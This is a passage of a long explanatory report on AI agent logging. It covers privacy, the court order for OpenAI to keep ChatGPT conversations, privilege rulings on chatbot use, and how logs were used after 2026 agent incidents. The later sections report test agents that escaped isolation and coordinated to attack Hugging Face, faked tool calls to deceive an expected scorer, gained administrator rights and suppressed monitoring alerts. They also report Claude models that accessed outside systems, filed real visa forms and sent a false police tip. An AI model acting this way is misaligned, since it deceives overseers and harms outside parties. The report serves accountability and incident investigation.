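The paper also proposes that a log show which tools the agent had available and which it used, as well as how much independence its designers allowed and how much it had at the time. For delegated work, the log should show the full chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started it, and the identity used for each tool call. If the purchasing agent used the buyer's account, it could reach everything she could. A separate account might have kept it out of a thread with a doctor's note attached.

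Pustozerova and colleagues want almost everything logged, including complete messages, all reasoning text, all data read and written, and even the authentication tokens that give an agent access to its tools. They want the agent's context and changes to its memory stored so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. They recognise that such logging conflicts with data minimisation, the principle of holding no more personal data than necessary, and leave how to balance the two to further research. Logging the tokens themselves is risky because anyone who reads a working token may be able to use it. An identifier for the token would usually be enough to trace an action.

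Like Ezell and colleagues, they separate a company's stored evidence from the report it discloses, and they add a security reason for doing so. An attacker might break into a system to trigger a legally required report, hoping it will reveal the company's secrets. They suggest that reports use broad categories, with no free text. This would protect privacy, but another factory that read only "misread instruction" would not have known to watch for agents that confuse yearly consumption with order size.

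According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73, which requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its present effect is doubtful because the amending law postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The duty arises only if there is harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. If an attacker took over an agent without causing such harm, the developer would not have to report it. US federal guidance of October 2026 instead defines a control incident by whether an agent acted, without being instructed to, against its operator's limits or oversight.

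### What existing tools capture and miss

Some of the proposed fields are easier to collect than others. The 16 approaches to agent logging that Wang and colleagues compared mostly capture inputs and outputs, because software can observe them directly. They capture reasoning and permissions less often, because someone has to make the agent expose them or attach them to the right action. When a log lacks the reasoning, a later tool can only infer it. Watson, for example, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Its reconstructions may help an engineer, but they are not evidence of what the model wrote.

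Logs also often fail to connect the records of different agents. If the purchasing agent asks a supplier's sales agent for a price, each company's log may be complete for its own agent, yet neither may show which of its messages match those in the other. Some approaches keep this connection, for example by passing an identifier with each delegated task, but most do so inconsistently or not at all.

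Most of the approaches also record from inside the agent's software. This gives them good information about the task, but they can miss what happens elsewhere on the computer. AgentSight instead monitors the operating system and the encrypted traffic to the model from outside. It can detect that an agent's command deleted a file, but then has to infer which task led to the command. Few approaches combine the two views. Both would be worth having for an agent that can run commands on a company's computers, since the record made inside the agent's software may be wrong or incomplete in the cases that matter most.

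Logs can also easily miss people's part in the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly exercised. In the valve-seal case, the approval request sent to the supervisor left out Tomas's remark about 500. Recording what she saw would be fairer to her than recording only that she accepted. Recording how long she looked and where she scrolled would reveal more about her attention, but it would also turn the agent's log into surveillance of her.

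### Candidate fields for an agent log

The fields below come mainly from Ezell and colleagues and from Pustozerova and colleagues, and the last one comes from Canada's locomotive rules. The privacy losses are estimates for an office agent that reads email.

| Field | Question it answers | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time, model version and settings | Which system acted, and can investigators run it again? | Low, though times can show when someone was working |
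| Standing instructions | What had the developer and deployer told the agent to do? | Low for individuals; may reveal business secrets |
| User's request | What did the person ask for? | High: keeps the user's own words, including naive questions |
| Full copy of emails, files and web pages read | Did the agent misread something, or did someone plant an instruction? | Very high: exposes people who never used the agent, such as Tomas |
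| Reference to the file and its version, without a copy | Which document did the agent open? | Lower, but file names can be revealing, and the original may disappear |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What exactly did the agent do? | Varies: low for a quantity of seals, high for a search of medical records |
| State of the tool before and after | Did the agent cause the error, or was it already there? | Moderate: may include other people's entries |
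| Reasoning trace | How did the agent explain its choice as it worked? | High: can repeat private facts after someone has removed the source |
| Memory reads and writes | When did false information enter, and when did the agent use it? | High: can build up a profile of a person over months |
| Permissions and account used | Was the agent allowed to do this, and on whose authority? | Moderate: ties actions to a named person |
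| Chain of delegation | Which person or agent started the task? | Moderate: shows who works with whom |
| What an approver saw and decided | Did anyone have a fair chance to stop the action? | Moderate; high if it also measures the approver's attention |
| Who has opened the log, and when | Has anyone read the record without a good reason? | Low: mainly concerns the people who read logs |

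## The court order to keep ChatGPT conversations

European law will set a minimum time for keeping some agent logs, and a lawsuit can require almost any record to be kept longer. In May 2025, a court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, had deleted. The dispute is about chats, but courts can use the same powers over agent logs.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They say OpenAI infringed their copyright by training its models on millions of articles, and again whenever ChatGPT reproduced an article in an answer. OpenAI says the training was fair use, a kind of copying that American law allows without permission. Stored conversations matter most to the claim about ChatGPT's answers, because they show what it told users.

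### What OpenAI deleted before the order

OpenAI kept most consumer conversations by default, and told the court that it had tens of billions of them. It deleted a conversation if the user asked or had chosen a setting called Temporary Chat. Even then, it held the conversation for another 30 days, its lawyer said at a hearing quoted in the News Plaintiffs' (2026) motion for sanctions against the company.

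The Times asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output in January 2024. A year later the news organisations asked for a court order. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could instead set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI said it was reluctant to preserve everything because of its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

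Wang had changed her mind by 13 May 2025, when she issued an *Order* directing OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep such data without an order, and the news organisations had told her that the volume of deleted chats was significant.

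The order was a legal hold with no end date. OpenAI told customers that it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses whose connections had zero data retention. Individuals were therefore covered even if they paid for Pro, while some companies were exempt under their contracts.

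### Wang's reasons

Two days later, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that the deleted chats would add little to the billions it had kept. In a second *Order*, Wang answered that this argument assumed the deleted chats were like the others. She described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. A sample of the remaining chats would then miss the evidence that the Times most wanted.

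Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is plausible, but people also delete chats about an illness or a divorce, and Wang cited no evidence of how common her hypothetical user was. She did ask the parties how to find out whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the rest. The court later ordered a sampling exercise, but the result is redacted in the public version of the sanctions motion.

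Wang left open the question of proportionality, the rule that the burden of discovery must fit the needs of the case. OpenAI had raised concerns about technical difficulties and its users' privacy, which she planned to discuss at a hearing on 27 May. At the hearing, she said that the order was "not forever" and that nobody would make the data public, as Bloomberg reported in *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

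A judge has good reason to impose a hold first and debate it afterwards, since the data may be deleted in the meantime. But users lost privacy before anyone had decided whether the case justified it. At least one ChatGPT user asked to join the case to object, and Wang refused.

### How the broad order ended

OpenAI and the news organisations agreed to end the ban on new deletions from 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let the company resume deleting chats, with two exceptions.

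OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already preserved, including those users had deleted, but it could now erase deleted chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to website domains the news organisations had identified, wherever the users were. The order did not require OpenAI to tell those account holders.

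### Twenty million conversations

Keeping the chats did not give the news organisations access to them. The organisations wanted a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. Chats started during the hold were therefore too recent to be in the sample.

OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million. It offered instead to search them for conversations involving the news organisations' work, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang ordered it to produce all of them after removing details that could identify people.

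OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that the conversations were private and cited a well-known law article on how often anonymisation fails. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

Wang thought that even chats containing none of the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to fair use, presumably because they show what else people do with ChatGPT. Searching only for the articles would have missed those chats. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists the three privacy safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order governing the use of evidence in the case.

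Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He was reviewing her ruling for clear error, so he did not have to decide whether he would have weighed them the same way.

Reducing the sample exposed fewer people, but it did not protect those whose chats were still in it. They depended on the other two safeguards, anonymisation and the protective order. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the ruling, dismisses both as "nonsense" because researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. The warning about anonymity is fair, since the events described in a chat can identify someone. But the commentary gives too little weight to the protective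 order, because a lawyer who tried to trace a user would risk punishment by the court.

OpenAI's first attempt at de-identification removed too much. The sample it produced in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. At a hearing, Wang said this came to over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

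#### The position in late 2026

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary* (2026). The order also covered parts of the journal of OpenAI's president.

In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and that it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone. They also say that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs while it held 78 million de-identified conversations that it could search. OpenAI replied that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite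 history'* (2026). If the allegation about deletions is right, OpenAI breached the court's order by deleting chats that some users had asked it to delete.

Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 4 September. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reported that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats. That is about one in every 830,000 chats. The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, which they consider skewed. Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by 2 November, when Rijo (2026) described the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

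### What a promise to delete is worth

A court overrode OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping data because of a dispute that had nothing to do with most of the people affected. Data that a company never stores are safer, because a legal hold cannot recover them.

The users were not parties to the case, so they depended mainly on OpenAI to defend their privacy, and the company had its own reasons for withholding the chats. In a separate privacy suit in August 2026, OpenAI argued that the user suing it had agreed to terms under which it might disclose her prompts to others, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A company can make both arguments and still believe in its users' privacy, but users should not have to rely on it to represent them.

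In Canada, the safety board, which is not being sued, can at least argue against releasing a cockpit recording. Wang could similarly have appointed a lawyer to argue for the users, at little cost compared with the rest of the litigation.

### When the user is a party

People's own lawsuits and prosecutions expose them more directly, because the other side knows who wrote the conversations. In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether American law protects what someone types into a chatbot while preparing a case. According to ComplexDiscovery, the decisions, *United States v. Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, came a week apart and reached opposite results.

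Attorney–client privilege and the work-product rule were both at issue. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product rule covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized copies when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the reports. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality, given that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to the authorities. Rakoff also rejected work-product protection because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to write the reports.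 He left open whether the answer would change if a lawyer had told the client to use Claude.

Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer in Michigan without a lawyer. The company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti rejected the demand because the material was her own preparation for the lawsuit. He also held that she had not given up this protection by typing the material into ChatGPT, since that would have required disclosing it to the company or in a way likely to reach the company. He regarded chatbots as tools, not as people to whom she had disclosed something.

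The rulings differ partly because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so nobody else could have directed her work. But the judges also disagreed about chatbots. Rakoff treated typing into one as telling an outside company, while Patti treated it as using a piece of software. Patti's view fits better with how courts treat email, which also passes through a provider's computers. Oddly, the two rulings together may give a person without a lawyer more protection than a client who uses a chatbot on his own initiative. Neither ruling binds other judges.

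#### Twelve public cases

In August 2026 the *Washington Post* reported finding chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

A teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In it, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. In Florida, OpenAI itself told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. The user pleaded guilty to charges brought after the report and received eight years' probation.

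OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny share of its users. Police can also find conversations on a suspect's phone or computer, as they did with Heppner, and then the provider's retention period makes no difference.

### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

On 5 June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the law might need an "AI privilege". He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Such a privilege would let users refuse to hand over their conversations, and would stop a court from getting them from the company instead.

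The best precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court protected conversations with psychotherapists. The court reasoned that patients would not speak openly without protection, so courts would gain little evidence by refusing it. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because people already tell them a great deal without privilege. It would be stronger if people stopped once they understood that courts could obtain their conversations.

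There are other objections to a privilege. A therapist has professional duties and can lose their licence for breaking confidentiality, whereas OpenAI scans conversations for danger and lets staff review some of them. A privilege without exceptions might have kept the Florida man's threats out of court. It would also have helped OpenAI in the copyright case, because a privilege belongs to the person who spoke, and nobody could have asked the anonymous people behind 20 million chats to waive it.

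These are good reasons to reject a complete privilege, but they don't rule out a limited protection closer to Canada's rule on cockpit recordings. A judge could read a person's chats in private and release only the passages that were necessary to the case and couldn't be replaced by other evidence. This would have worked in the teenager's case, because the companies may have needed some of his messages about social media but probably not his question about his father. It wouldn't help with bulk demands like the one in New York, because no judge could read 20 million chats.

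### Do people hold back when they expect to be watched?

Most of the measured evidence comes from an earlier disclosure. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the agency's monitoring of internet use. Researchers could then compare people's behaviour before and after the disclosure.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising, but after the disclosures they fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and then kept declining. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) examined Google searches in 41 countries and found that people searched less for terms that raters thought might get a user into trouble with the US government.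 Neither study could rule out every other cause, such as a change in the news, but both found the drop in subjects that people afraid of surveillance would be expected to avoid.

Other behaviour changed less. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) found that interest in privacy rose after the same news but soon faded. People may avoid a few risky subjects without changing their general habits.

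Surveys can give much larger numbers, especially when they ask about hypothetical situations. In a survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, Penney (2017) found that 62% would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they knew the government was monitoring them. When the Pew Research Center (2015) asked Americans what they had already done, 17% of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had changed their use of search engines at least somewhat. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but people's predictions about their own behaviour are clearly a poor substitute for records of it.

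The evidence on chatbots is mostly about what users believe. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Some wrongly thought that these conversations had the same legal protection as those with a licensed therapist. Such a small group of volunteers cannot show how common the mistake is, but the study suggests that some people are candid with chatbots because they misunderstand their legal position. Interviews also can't show whether these people would write less if they knew they lacked this protection.

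OpenAI has data that could help to answer this. It gave the news organisations figures on the use of Temporary Chat up to late March 2025 and from April to July, which includes the order of 13 May. The public version of the sanctions motion redacts those figures. Weekly figures would be better, because they could show whether people changed their settings, deleted more conversations or stopped asking about illness and the law in the days after the news.

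### When the record comes from an agent

People can partly protect themselves from a chatbot's log by leaving things out of what they type. This works less well with an agent that has access to email and files, because the agent copies material that other people wrote for other purposes. The buyer at the pump factory typed one harmless sentence, and the agent copied her colleague's doctor's note into its log. If people start to hold back because of agents, they may do so in ordinary emails to anyone whose software might read them.

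Legal advice could enter a log in the same way. Suppose the factory's lawyer had emailed the buyer about a dispute with the seal supplier, and the purchasing agent had opened the email while looking for the quantity. The supplier could cite *Heppner* to argue that the factory had shared the advice with an outside company, while the factory could cite *Warner* to argue that it had only used a tool. A court would have to choose between these arguments, because neither decision was about an agent that found a lawyer's email by itself.

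Keeping no log would not solve the factory's problem. In ComplexDiscovery's model essay on privilege, a fictional student concludes under questioning that privilege can exist without a record, but its owner may be unable to assert it. To assert privilege, the factory would have to show what the agent read and where it sent the contents, and metadata might be enough for that.

A legal hold also preserves more information when the record comes from an agent. If the agent's provider were under an order like the one of May 2025, it would keep its copy even after Tomas deleted the doctor's note from his mailbox and the buyer deleted the thread from hers. Tomas might never learn that the copy existed.

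## How logs were used after the AI agent incidents of 2026

The ChatGPT conversations that a court made OpenAI keep were mostly about other people's private matters. In the second half of 2026, investigators turned to the logs that AI developers keep of their own agents during testing. These logs contain few users' words, so keeping them intrudes less on privacy. But they can show that a company lost control of its agents, which gives the company a reason to be careful about who reads them.

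### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program and one specified weakness to break in through. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many found a way to exchange messages. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

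Hugging Face noticed the incident before OpenAI did. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the complaint that began California's lawsuit in November (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had logs of what the attackers did on its servers, and its staff reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. It concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But it could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, because only OpenAI had those records.

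OpenAI had an agent log of each run, a transcript that included the agent's reasoning trace. It also had the messages the agents had left for one another in the storage of an internal software library. Investigators called this the message board. Nobody had designed it as a log, but it became one of the two main sources for the outside investigation.

### METR's access and its terms

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

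For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its drafts that this left gaps. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. Some of these were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. OpenAI attested that it had redacted none of them.

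The second set was much better evidence because METR could use the message board to check how complete it was, rather than having to trust OpenAI's selection. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

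METR's access had limits:

- **Data.** The investigators could ask for datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.
- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. They left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems.
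- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed METR to print 30 verbatim extracts from reasoning traces, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions marked in the text. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

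The investigation was narrower than METR thinks one should be. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

Accident investigators do not need an airline's invitation, and the airline cannot strike passages from their report. METR needed a developer to invite it, and it hopes for more invitations. In a footnote, its investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions. Aviation's rule is meant to keep witnesses candid, but here the people writing the report were under pressure.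 METR deserves credit for admitting this, though readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

### What the logs established

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The figure of 1,200 is close to a count of the transcripts that matched OpenAI's search. The figure of 700 is probably less exact, because it depends on a judgement about which agents had taken part.

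The reasoning traces also changed the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the code that would prove success, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained the wrong way. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing answers was a lesser motive, because many agents were already sure that their task had no answer.

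Hugging Face reasonably concluded from what it could see that the agents wanted answers. But the right fix depends on the agents' motive. A developer worried about stolen answers would restrict access to them, which would do little about agents that had impossible tasks and expected a scorer to check how they had worked. The need to tell these motives apart is a practical reason to keep reasoning traces, at least in tests.

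The agents also damaged the log by trying to deceive a scorer they believed would read it, though OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool calls, in which the log shows one command but the computer ran another. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials like this one. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning traces, and METR was unsure why.

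### What METR could not establish

When a container (the sealed-off computing space in which an agent works) reset itself, it wiped the agent's recent activity from the transcript. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them, and it tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Without the estimates, METR could not have worked out which agents prompted others to join, which supports Pustozerova and colleagues' call for a time on every logged event.

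The copy of the message board dates from 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR thinks this unlikely but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had continuously copied the messages to storage the agents could not reach, this uncertainty would not exist.

The transcripts were too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. One of the reading agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described an agent's malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but was not confident that it would have caught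 them.

This weakens the finding about motive more than it weakens the counts, because identifying a motive requires interpreting the text. Still, the agents stated their aim repeatedly, and the investigators read some of those passages themselves. A second team using another company's model would be a useful check, if OpenAI allowed it.

### California's lawsuit

State governments had begun asking for the records before METR finished. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A company that deleted transcripts after receiving such a letter would struggle to defend itself in court, even though the letter is not a court order like the one in the ChatGPT case. Alabama announced a subpoena, a formal legal demand for evidence, on 24 August (Alabama Attorney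 General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served one on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

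California's complaint against OpenAI draws on published findings and on what OpenAI told the state. Xinhua reports that the complaint puts the number of attacking agents at about 700, the figure METR published in August. The Associated Press story *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two more sources, both published by OpenAI. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

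The state's lawyers do not seem to have had the logs. The California Attorney General's Office said OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, METR's three investigators had read far more of the evidence than the government that was suing.

OpenAI had also admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint, it had disclosed only 27 of those incidents to the public. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California was singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports as evidence of the company's openness, though California was also using OpenAI's disclosures to support its case.

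A cautious lawyer at another AI company might conclude from the lawsuit that publishing reports is dangerous. But secrecy also looks risky, because the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is among the lawsuit's most damaging allegations. Legal shields for incident reports could change how companies weigh these risks, though a shield that also covered undisclosed incidents would reward companies for not disclosing them.

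OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks. According to OpenAI's opponent in court, the company gave California very little, though Pusateri says it has engaged constructively with the state. This difference is what one would expect if companies are more open with people who cannot punish them. But it is one case, and the comparison is inexact because California wanted details of every incident, while METR had agreed to study one and to let OpenAI redact the report.

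### How Anthropic searched its old logs

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the test wrongly. GovTech reported that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed at the time.

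That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material to share with METR. They contained a fourth case, from January, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

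Outsiders therefore prompted the first two discoveries, one by disclosing their own incident and the other by preparing to read Anthropic's transcripts. The second discovery shows an easily missed benefit of outside access. Preparing the material for METR's researchers was enough to uncover the January case, so they did not have to find it themselves.

#### The visa forms and the police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes less serious behaviour. Some Claude models had worked around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and others had submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

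In one test, agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. They did so after practice versions of the site failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). The department had processed none of the applications when the error was discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

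In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. On 18 July the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

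Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it and 19 days after the company published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. The company had searched for agents breaking into systems, and filling in a public form would not have looked like a break-in.

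| Event | Date | Detection | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, which told OpenAI | Public announcement on 21 July |
| Claude model gains access to an outside system (the fourth case) | January | August | Affected parties and public by 9 September |
| Claude agent files one visa application | May | By 9 October | Agency and public by 9 October |
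| Claude agents file 19 visa applications | August | By 9 October | Agency and public by 9 October |
| Claude model sends false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police and public by 9 October |

The January case took about seven months to find. A 30-day retention period would have erased the transcripts of that case and of the police tip before anyone looked for them. The logs existed from the day of each event, so better recording would not have shortened these delays. Anthropic needed to search the logs sooner, and broadly enough to catch behaviour nobody had thought to prohibit.

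Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The system had flagged the tip as spam, so no detective had followed it up. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic clearly changed its testing after someone read a log, but this was not a change in what anyone was willing to write down.

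### The federal "Key Practices"

The White House responded to Anthropic's report by demanding that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement. Cross reports that the White House's AI task force, created on 4 October, called this "not optional". *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also describes disclosure as a requirement.

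The detailed federal guidance is voluntary. In October 2026, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. *Key Practices* contains ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls these systems "super intelligence" (SI), the term US agencies now use for AI.

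#### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and the action compromises the rules or safeguards the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. The rules can be implicit, and nobody outside the company has to suffer harm. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

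The Hugging Face attack easily fits the first definition. The police tip probably does too, because a ban on lying to detectives is clearly an implicit rule, but a company could argue that one message in a spam folder was not "significant". The order for 5,000 valve seals would not count, because the agent misread an email and then asked for approval as the factory required. EchoLeak would not count either, even if someone had exploited it, because the hidden instructions would have come from an attacker. Investigators would need the agent's log just as much in those two cases, so a company that kept full logs only for control incidents would lose useful evidence.

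Including near-misses is sensible because the log may be the only sign that they happened. If a network filter blocks an agent's attempt to reach an outside server, for example, no victim will report it. Aviation investigators lost such a record after a near-miss at San Francisco, when the aircraft landed safely and its recorder overwrote the approach.

#### What the guidance asks companies to do about evidence

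The fourth practice is to validate and secure the monitors for unexpected activity. OpenAI's October report on agents that switched off monitoring shows why a company should not assume its monitors will keep working. The fifth practice, part of the response to an incident, is to collect, retain and analyse evidence.

Several of the preparatory steps also affect what evidence will exist. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to:

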